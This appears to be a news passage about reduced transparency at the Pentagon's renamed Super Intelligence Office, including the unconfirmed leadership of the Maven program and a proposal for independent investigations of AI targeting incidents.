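Less information about the people in charge has been available since the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent reports that the office's redesigned website no longer gives basic details about its priorities and structure. Its leadership page now lists only Cameron Stanley and Andy Mapes, the principal deputy.

Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who directs the Maven program. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior positions in the office were vacant. The spokespeople did not answer questions about Solsbury's current role or give an updated description of how the office is organized.

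Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail". A former military official said that without transparency there was a real risk of misuse. Publishing the program leader's name would not make Maven more accurate, and the department may have given the information to Congress privately. The office was still changing the website in late November, so it may be unfinished, but that would not explain why the spokespeople declined to confirm the name when a reporter asked.

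An article in Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations of incidents involving AI targeting, modeled on aviation accident investigations, with guaranteed access to the evidence. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators would want to know what the software showed each reviewer, which warnings it gave and who could override them. They would normally start by asking the program's director to preserve the records.
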